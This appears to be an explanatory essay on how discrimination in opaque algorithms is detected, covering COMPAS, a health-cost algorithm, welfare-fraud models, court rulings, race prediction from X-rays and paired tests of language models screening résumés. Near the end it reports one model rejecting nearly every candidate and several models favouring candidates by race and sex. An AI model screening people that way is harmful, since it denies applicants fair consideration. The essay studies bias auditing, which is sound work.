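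Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that the guess was wrong. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave the violence score as a weighted sum in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. To check this, the researchers found the lowest raw score at each age. The people with these scores often had no previous record, and every other item in the formula should only raise a score, so their scores should show the effect of age alone. If the guide was correct, these lowest scores would fall on a straight line when plotted against age.

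On the reconstructed curve for the general reoffending score, each year of age lowered the raw score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, by 0.033 points from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 points after that. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age bands, with everyone from 25 to 45 in the middle one. Its comparison therefore treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, although the curve puts them almost 0.8 points apart. Race and age are correlated in the Broward data. If the Black defendants in a band were younger on average than the white ones, the comparison would have attributed some of the effect of youth to race.

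Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each person's COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of their linear model only from 0.573 to 0.562 points, and three more flexible methods improved by similar amounts. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

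A small improvement in prediction can accompany a sizeable gap between groups, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds. By a rough calculation, if half the defendants were Black, a constant gap of about 0.22 points between Black defendants and others with similar records would account for that improvement in the linear model's error. For defendants under 33, being four years younger makes the same difference on the researchers' own curve.

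COMPAS scores could differ by race even if race were not an input. Rudin and colleagues expected the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use to be highly correlated with race, but they had no data on them. One COMPAS question asks how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The reanalysis undermines ProPublica's evidence about race but does not show that the score is unbiased, and the researchers acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction of it.

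Northpointe's reply came close to conceding the point about age. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote the company as calling the guide's formula a "clearly informal description" and saying that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. They respond, fairly, that the formula was an equation. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin, Wang and Coker had counted charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, a clearer relationship between COMPAS scores and criminal history began to appear.

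There was similar confusion about how many inputs COMPAS used. Critics often wrote that it used 137, the number of items on its questionnaire. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of these items assess defendants' needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26.

Secrecy therefore led to years of argument over facts that Northpointe could have settled in a page. It also hid possible mistakes about individuals. Rudin and colleagues describe a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, who received the lowest possible score for violence. They couldn't tell whether someone had entered his record wrongly, the software had miscalculated, or the formula, correctly applied, gave him that score.

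None of this happened because the model was too complex to understand. Northpointe says COMPAS is a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, with a small set of transformed inputs, and much simpler published models predict reoffending about as well. The company also said that every agency using the score already had full access to its variables and logic. Defendants and outside researchers did not have that access.

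ProPublica published its data and code, so critics could check its analysis in a way that nobody could check Northpointe's. Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports an important error in the data sets that the reporters built to study two-year reoffending. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, concludes that the reporters relied on faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. Rudin and colleagues say they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because it was public.

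### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had much better access, which gave them a much clearer answer in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

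The researchers worked with a hospital that used the algorithm, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. Through the hospital, they obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with the patients' later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. They also knew what kinds of data went into the scores and what label the algorithm was trained to predict.

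The algorithm did not use race, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The bias came from the label the algorithm was trained to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care the following year. The algorithm predicted this about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

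An outsider who knew only that the algorithm measured "risk" could easily have tested it against cost, found it well calibrated, and judged it unbiased. Proving the bias required a second measure of need that the algorithm had not been trained on.

Obermeyer and colleagues report three estimates of what a correction would do, and the most quoted comes from a simulation. Whenever a white patient just above the 97th percentile was healthier than a Black patient just below it, the researchers swapped them, and they continued until Black and white patients near the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used illnesses recorded during the year the algorithm was predicting, so no real model could have made them in advance.

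The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and excluded race, differing only in the label.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
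| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict patients' health instead of their cost almost doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The health model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the programme's intended purpose.

The third estimate comes from the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A revised label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

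The study also gives a rare measurement of how much human review helps. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had ignored the doctors and enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors corrected very little of the bias, although they could see each patient's records.

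Obermeyer and colleagues traced the disparity to the label, but they could not say exactly why Black patients cost less. Everyone in the study had insurance, but they suggest that poverty still makes it harder to reach care and that many Black patients trust doctors less. They also cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors. The hospital's records don't show how much each of these factors contributes to the lower costs, but a better label fixed most of the problem even though that question remained open.

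The researchers needed to know little about how the model worked internally, and did not have to trace how it combined thousands of diagnosis codes and payments. The same method would have worked on a neural network that nobody could interpret, provided that they knew the label it was trained to predict and had the patients' records.

### A credit card and two welfare-fraud models

New York's financial regulator had similarly good access when it investigated the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs. In 2019 a software entrepreneur complained on social media that his credit limit was many times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar experiences. The bank's staff could not give customers a satisfactory explanation, and many people assumed the algorithm discriminated against women.

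The New York State Department of Financial Services used its legal powers to obtain the bank's lending policies and applicants' data. In March 2021, after investigating for more than a year, it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit profiles had received similar results, and differences within couples reflected their individual credit histories. The department did criticise the bank for poor customer service and for a lack of transparency, which had made a lawful system look discriminatory.

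The finding covers only people with similar credit profiles, so it does not show that the card treated women fairly overall. Comparing such people leaves out any effect that comes from differences in the profiles themselves. If some wives had short credit histories because the household accounts were in their husbands' names, the comparison would not count their resulting lower limits as a disparity. In causal terms, the department treated credit history as a legitimate route by which sex could affect credit limits, as American lending law generally does.

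Reporters used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the model that Rotterdam had used to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations, along with training data. Unlike ProPublica, which never had the model it investigated, they could alter a recipient's details and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch could each raise it. The model did not use ethnicity as an input, but language was an obvious proxy for it. Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* published the analysis in March 2023, after the city had suspended the model.

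This traces bias inside the model quite well. Bias from the training data was harder to trace, because the labels came from past investigations and the city had not chosen all its targets at random. If investigators had looked harder at single mothers, they would have found more violations among them, and the model would have learned to associate single mothers with violations. Records of the people the city investigated cannot show how many violations it missed among everyone else.

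Amsterdam tried to prevent bias in its own model, Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in June 2025, with the city's cooperation. Officials chose a type of model that people could interpret, left out sensitive inputs and tested for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds too often, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live trial, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often, and the city abandoned the project.

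Amsterdam had almost complete access and a readable model, and it found the disparity quickly. But it couldn't guarantee that a correction made on old data would hold for new applicants. More transparency about the model's parameters would not have solved this, because whether the correction holds depends on who applies.

### Whether algorithms are easier to examine than people

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, argues that human decision-makers are opaque too, and that algorithms can be easier to examine for discrimination. A manager who rejects an applicant can lie about the reason or be unaware of it, and nobody can rerun the manager's decision with a different name on the form. An algorithm's builders have to specify the outcome it predicts, the data it learns from and the inputs it may use. If they keep records of those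 choices, investigators can examine each one and test how the model responds to altered inputs.

The health-care study, which Mullainathan co-wrote, best illustrates this argument. The researchers found the decision that caused the bias, measured its effect and tried alternatives, all within one data set. A statistical model can be corrected for everyone at once, but no one could retrain a hospital's doctors on a different definition of need and compare the results as quickly. Rudin and colleagues hold a related view about criminal justice. They oppose secret scores, but they also think that judges who decide without data are black boxes, and more biased and inconsistent ones.

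But the argument assumes that investigators can run the model and have the training data, the label, the candidate inputs and a record of each person's group. Kleinberg and colleagues recognise this, and want the law to require companies to keep such records and make them available for examination. Without that requirement, their comparison is much weaker. Chesterman notes in *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020) that judges usually have to give reasons, which higher courts can check for errors. Northpointe, by contrast, did not tell defendants how COMPAS had calculated their scores.

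People are also easier to study than the argument implies. The health-care researchers measured the doctors' contribution to enrolment from the same records they used to study the algorithm. Group disparities are just as visible in data on human decisions as in data on an algorithm's. The special advantage of an algorithm is that investigators can rerun it, but that is the access that owners of commercial models most often refuse.

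### How courts deal with opacity

When evidence is missing, courts have to decide which side is disadvantaged. In a Wisconsin case Chesterman describes, it was the defendant, Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a stolen vehicle. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, citing his COMPAS score among other reasons. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could find out how the software had produced the score.

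The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016, stressing that the score was only advisory. It required future reports to include a warning to judges that the formula is proprietary. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, points out that the judge therefore understood the score no better than the defence did. A judge who doesn't know how heavily the score weighs age, for instance, can't sensibly adjust it for a defendant's progress in drug treatment.

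Chesterman argues that courts need new remedies only for models that even experts cannot explain. Courts can order disclosure of secret systems, which should be the easy case, and can call experts to explain complicated ones. On that view, the court in Loomis had an ordinary remedy available and chose not to use it.

In 1989, the European Court of Justice ruled on pay at the Danish company Danfoss, where employees received individual supplements under criteria they could not see. Women earned less than men on average, but no woman could show which criterion was responsible. The court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that the average pay of a relatively large number of women is lower than men's, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. EU equality directives have since included similar shifts in the burden of proof.

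This rule suits opaque models well because someone challenging the lender with the 20-point gap would not have to establish whether postcode or income caused it. The lender would have to explain the gap or lose. But the claimant needs figures for the group, which an employee may be able to get from a union and a rejected applicant usually can't get. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the same court held that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired instead. It added that a refusal to disclose any information could be part of the evidence of discrimination.

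The court addressed individual explanations in February 2025, in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as poor. The court ruled that EU data-protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a step-by-step description too detailed for her to understand would be enough. The court suggested that it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the relevant authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

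Such an explanation helps catch errors but is weak evidence about discrimination. The customer could learn that her address lowered her score without learning that it also lowered the scores of most people of her ethnicity. *Danfoss* requires a reason once a disparity has been shown, whereas *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* provides for a reason but no information about disparities. A claimant challenging an opaque model would need both evidence of the disparity and the reason for it.

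In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that screening software from Workday, which supplies personnel systems to employers, discriminated by race, age, disability and sex. A federal judge in California has allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she provisionally let older applicants sue together. Claims under California law also survived in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

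No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two motions that Workday filed on November 10, 2026. Workday asked the judge to refuse class actions covering potentially millions of applicants and to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the great majority of them. Employers can switch these features on or off, so a rejected applicant doesn't know whether a model was involved.

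Workday also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained through the court contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It adds that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. These are a defendant's arguments, and applicants' descriptions of their rejections do not show rejection rates. But if Workday is right about the data, three years of litigation have not produced a table of outcomes by age, the starting point for any test of disparity. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

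American law lets plaintiffs challenge a neutral rule that has unequal effects, which should help when nobody can prove intent. The federal government has largely stopped pursuing such cases since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Private plaintiffs can still bring these claims in employment cases, because the Civil Rights Act expressly allows them and an executive order cannot repeal it. But they are now unlikely to get much help from federal investigators, who have the power to demand data.

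Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Applicants would still need evidence that the software had treated them worse.

### Cases that nobody finds

The known cases are a poor sample of biased systems, because each of them required unusual access. ProPublica picked Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The Dutch models belonged to city governments, which have to answer information requests. Private insurers, landlords and employers don't have to, so they rarely appear among the known cases. The Apple Card inquiry began because married couples happened to compare their credit limits, but rejected job applicants who don't know each other can't compare their results.

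No one knows how many systems investigators have examined and found to be fair. When the psychologist Sarah Desmarais and a colleague reviewed 19 American risk-assessment tools in 2013, they found that most had been tested only once or twice, often by the people who had built them. Desmarais told ProPublica that she could find no substantial research on whether the scores were racially biased. No one can calculate a rate of discrimination from five or six famous cases, or use them to show whether opaque models discriminate more than readable ones or than people.

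The known cases probably also overrepresent bias with simple causes. A journalist or a doctor can recognise and describe a badly chosen label or an input for language skills. A model that disadvantaged one group through a combination of forty individually harmless inputs would be much harder to expose, and anyone who noticed the disparity might well attribute it to legitimate differences between applicants. These cases therefore do not show that complexity seldom hides discrimination, because discrimination hidden in this way is the least likely to have been discovered.

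## Experiments on how models recover group membership from other data

A model without an input for race or sex can still treat people much as if it had one, because its other inputs often contain the same information. Many weak proxies are enough, even if no single input is a strong one. Researchers call this redundant encoding.

### How weak signals combine

Suppose the lender's groups A and B are the same size, and its application form asks 25 yes-or-no questions. For each question, 60% of group A and 40% of group B answer yes. Within each group, the answers are independent of one another. Someone who sees just one answer and guesses "A" for yes and "B" for no will be right only 60% of the time.

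Bayes' rule shows how to combine the answers. The odds that an applicant belongs to A start at 1 to 1. Each yes multiplies them by 60/40, or 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. For an applicant with 15 yeses and 10 noes, the noes cancel all but five of the yeses, so the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

Suppose loan officers used to approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, purely because of their group. The lender deletes the group column and trains a model to predict the officers' decisions from the answers alone. The best prediction for each applicant is 40% plus 20 percentage points times the probability that the applicant belongs to A, or about 58% for the applicant with 15 yeses. If the lender approves people at the predicted rates, much of the old gap returns.

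| Number of questions | Correct guesses of an applicant's group | Approval gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 68% | 3.5 points |
| 25 | 85% | 11.2 points |
| 101 | 98% | 18.7 points |

Deleting the group column removes nearly all of the original 20-point gap when there is one question, but almost none when there are 101. The model doesn't need to infer anyone's group as a separate step, and an inspector would find only 101 small weights.

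Real inputs overlap, so they add less information than independent ones. If all 25 questions were really about the applicant's neighbourhood, the later ones would reveal little new. But text and images contain far more than 25 signals. The name of a college in a CV can be one of them. Researchers have also found features associated with race inside language models that read clinical notes.

### Predicting race from medical images

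Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) reported in *Reading Race* that ordinary neural networks could tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believed nobody could do. The team's later journal article is *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, by Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022).

The researchers trained networks on images labelled with patients' self-reported race. The data included about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections and several smaller sets of other images. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random patient of a given race higher than a random patient of another race. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

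| Images | AUC on new patients from the same collection | AUC on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 or 0.91 (the article gives both) | – |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | – |

None of the obvious explanations accounted for these results. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while the image networks scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar build. Diagnoses predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61, and the networks did just as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease. For mammograms, breast density and age together had an AUC of 0.61. Dimming the brightest parts of chest X-rays, which removes information about bone density, left the networks' AUC at about 0.95. Age, sex, disease and body build combined predicted race with an AUC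 of only 0.65.

A single question on the lender's form would give an AUC of 0.6, so these tests do not rule out that the models combine many such signals. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be part of the explanation. They also report an AUC of 0.75 for a model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, well below their other chest X-ray results. Disease may therefore matter more than the other tests suggest, although a smaller training set could also explain the drop.

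Networks could predict race even from heavily degraded images. When a filter removed the broad shapes and kept only fine texture, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays, but networks trained on them still predicted race well. In tests of lower resolution, the AUC was above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels and stayed above chance at 4 by 4. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

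Banerjee and colleagues also divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks given only one square from the top row reached 0.87 or 0.88, but those given only the middle square of the bottom row reached just 0.60. The information is spread over most of the image, much as group membership is spread over the lender's questions.

Neither paper tested radiologists on the same task. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, to identify patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. They were fairly good at identifying sex, much worse at age, and barely better than chance at race. A simple classifier using the activations of CheXzero, a medical model, reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black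 patients.

The comparison was slightly uneven, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice. But hospitals don't train radiologists to recognise race, so a radiologist who checked a model's diagnoses one at a time would have little chance of noticing that it treated Black patients differently. Comparing error rates between groups could still reveal the difference.

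### Possible sources of the signal

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify what the networks were detecting. They doubted that the cause was differences in how hospitals take X-rays, because the networks also worked at other hospitals and when trained on images from a single type of equipment.

Later studies make those differences look more important. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links the recognition of race to X-ray settings. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) list the position from which the image is taken among the major contributors. They also cite an experiment that predicted race using only the number of pixels of each brightness in an X-ray. A network could rely on such cues and still succeed at other American hospitals if they share a habit,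 such as X-raying one group in bed more often.

*RadDiff* (2026) describes a search for cues that people can put into words. The researchers trained a network to predict race from 15,000 chest X-rays and selected the images of white and Asian patients that it classified with more than 95% confidence. An automated system then described how the two sets differed. Most of the differences it found were in medical procedures and context, and few were in anatomy. The researchers concluded that non-biological factors largely drive the predictions. This evidence is suggestive, but the network may not rely on the differences that the system found. The system could also miss cues that are hard to describe, such as the fine texture that remained after Gichoya and colleagues filtered their images.

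*Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) tries to separate anatomy from image contrast. One of its datasets has 84 Black participants, too few for firm conclusions about race.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

Training a network to recognise race from images shows only that the images contain information about race. Showing that a disease model discriminates also requires evidence that the model encodes race, that it uses race in its diagnoses, and that this use is wrong. Gichoya and colleagues move between these claims too quickly. They write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" (recognising race) to produce different health outcomes, but their experiments established no new disparities in diagnosis.

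A model encodes an attribute if someone can recover it from the model's activations. Researchers usually test this by replacing the last layer of a trained disease model and training only the new layer to predict race. With this test, Banerjee and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.86 for Black patients.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues repeated the test on networks that could not have learned to use race in a diagnosis. These are the networks' AUCs on X-rays from a Californian hospital.

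| Original training of the network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random parameters) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs scored as well on this test as the disease models, although it had never been trained on X-rays. Its activations keep a lot of information about any picture, and some of that information is related to race. Likewise, anyone could recover an applicant's group from 101 answers in the lender's files, even if the lender's model used only one of them. A high score on this test is therefore necessary but far from sufficient to show that a model uses race.

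The AUC for race also depends heavily on which images researchers use. When Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays and one image per patient, the AUC was just 0.64.

### Fairness gaps and attempts to correct them

Encoding might still matter in practice if models that encode more also treat groups less equally. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study led from MIT, tested this. The researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the training method and its settings. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in how often a model misses disease in people who have it.

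Models that were better at predicting demographics tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that decide whether an X-ray is normal, 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect a collapsed lung. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues present this correlation as confirmation that the models use demographic shortcuts, though they acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it. The correlation is evidence of shortcuts but doesn't prove that the models use them, because a training method that makes a model pick up more detail could strengthen the encoding and widen the gap without one causing the other.

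The researchers then tried to correct the models. One approach gives more weight during training to whichever group the model serves worst. Another, adversarial training, penalises the model when a second network can recover a patient's group from the model's activations. In the Boston data, both could close a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults in the rate of missed cases of an enlarged heart, with little loss of overall accuracy. But among models that decide whether an X-ray is normal, those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

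The corrections often failed at new hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the Boston models on five other collections and compared 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute. For age and fluid around the lungs, a model's fairness gap in Boston closely matched the pattern elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were weak.

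A model trained in California missed disease equally often in women and men there. In Boston, its error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men. A hospital that buys such a model can't rely on the developer's test results, even if the developer reported them honestly.

Models chosen because they encoded the least about patients' groups had smaller gaps at other hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training also gave the smallest average gaps at other hospitals, although Trafton calls its advantage slight in MIT's own account of the work, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. There is less evidence for race than for age or sex because only the Boston and Californian collections recorded race.

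Other researchers have tried to disguise the cues in the images themselves. Wang and colleagues report in *Drop the shortcuts* that altering images during training and testing can make models fairer. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the area around the lungs. At an outside hospital, cropping lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 there, but rose slightly at the hospital that supplied the training data.

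### Tests of whether disease models use race

A more direct test is to remove race from a model's activations and see what happens to its diagnoses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They tested ten kinds of finding with six existing image models, four trained on everyday images and two on medical ones. For each patient attribute, including race, they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from that attribute, then retrained the last layer.

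A classifier could distinguish Black from white patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing race lowered the AUC for diagnosis by only 0.0015. The classifier was less accurate at identifying heart failure, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing heart failure lowered the AUC for diagnosis by 0.018, twelve times as much. Removing race also reduced the gap in diagnostic AUC between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups only slightly, from 0.071 to 0.070.

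These models' racial gaps therefore did not come from any simple reliance on race. The models may still use race in a more complicated way, since another neural network could recover it after the subtraction with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also trained only the last layer, whereas Yang and colleagues trained whole networks for each diagnosis, which gives a model more opportunity to encode race in its activations.

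Part of the gap in error rates between Black and white patients may come from the mix of patients in the test data. In the Boston collection, Glocker and colleagues found that their model wrongly labeled 25% of Black patients with a finding as healthy, compared with 19% of white patients. But the Black patients were younger on average and had different rates of disease. When the researchers resampled the test data to balance race, age and disease, the same model's error rates were 21% and 20%.

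Resampling did not remove every gap. In the Californian data, the model still detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of Black patients who had it, compared with 78% of white patients. A gap that disappears after resampling still affects the hospital's actual patients, because they are not balanced by age and disease.

### When using group membership is wrong

Even if an auditor proved that a model used race, sex or age, the use could still be legitimate. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue that a model trained without error will use group membership whenever its training data link the group to the diagnosis. They explain that this link can arise when groups differ in how common a disease is, how it looks on a scan, or how doctors label it.

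A link between group membership and disease in the data can have an innocent cause or an unfair one. Older people have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, so a model that reads brain scans should take age into account, and adversarial training to remove age would make it worse. In a collection of skin images, one racial group may seem to have more disease only because its members have less access to a clinic and appear in the data less often. A model that learned this difference would misjudge patients wherever access was equal. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the link would still exist in a setting without the bias.

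Equal accuracy is not always the right standard. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, and even the best possible model may detect it less accurately in one sex. But scans can also differ because doctors in one area refer patients later, when the disease is more advanced. Jones and colleagues doubt that correcting the model can solve that problem in general without better data.

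It is harder to judge whether a model should use race than whether it should use age. Yang and colleagues point out that race may affect disease indirectly, for example through poverty, and that such effects vary between places and over time. A model that used race as a stand-in for poverty might make better predictions in Boston and worse ones elsewhere.

Biased labels are the hardest to detect. If doctors missed a disease more often in Black patients, a model trained on their diagnoses would repeat the mistake. The test data usually come from the same doctors, so the model's errors would count as correct answers and the measured gap between groups could be zero. Resampling can't fix this, and Glocker and colleagues conclude that someone would have to relabel the images.

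## Paired tests of language models and the reasons the models give

Some employers now screen applications with language models, neural networks trained on huge collections of text to continue any text they receive. A language model reads the whole résumé, which contains many more possible proxies than the lender's 25 questions. But researchers can change one detail of a résumé and see whether the decision changes. They can also ask the model for its reasons, which seem to show the internal pathway.

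### The experiment behind paired tests

Researchers took the method from a study of human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, each randomly assigned an African-American-sounding or a White-sounding name. According to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American names had to send about 15.

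Because the names were assigned at random, differences in the applicants' qualifications could not explain the gap. The experiment showed that names affected callbacks but not why, since an employer could reject the same résumé for different reasons. NBER mentions two possible reasons, prejudice and a belief that race signals lower productivity. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence for a third, that employers inferred social class from the names.

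Paired tests can be more exact with language models than with human employers. An employer might notice two copies of one résumé, but a model that handles each request separately can judge the same résumé under both names. If a researcher tests 1,000 résumés this way, only the version with the White name might get an interview in 70 pairs, and only the version with the Black name in 40. The other 890 pairs don't affect the gap in interview rates because both versions get the same decision. The gap is therefore (70 − 40) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

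McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, checks whether a split as uneven as 70 to 40 could easily arise by chance. The test statistic is (|70 − 40| − 1)² / (70 + 40), or about 7.6. If the names made no difference, a value at least that high would occur less than 1% of the time.

A paired test measures only the effect of the signal that the researcher changes. If the lender's Model 2 received applicants' names and ignored them, swapping the names would not change its decisions, but the 20-point disparity between the groups would remain. If the lender instead raised group B's approval rate by 3 points because of its members' names, a 17-point disparity would remain.

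### Hiring tests with realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran paired tests on 111 real résumés from IT workers, changing the names and pronouns. They tested three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four models with openly downloadable parameters: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. In one setting they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly every candidate.

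Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was several paragraphs long. One explicitly prohibited favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them. The main results are averages over the four instructions.

With simple prompts, the open models had racial gaps of less than about 2 points, in line with earlier research that had found such instructions effective. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

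Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points on average, and 15 with particular instructions. They always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page and might have explained the direction. The gaps were also in the same direction for a job in Texas at Palantir, a data-analysis company.

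Small changes to the prompt had hard-to-predict effects. When the commercial models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap found with Meta's details in the prompt disappeared. It returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

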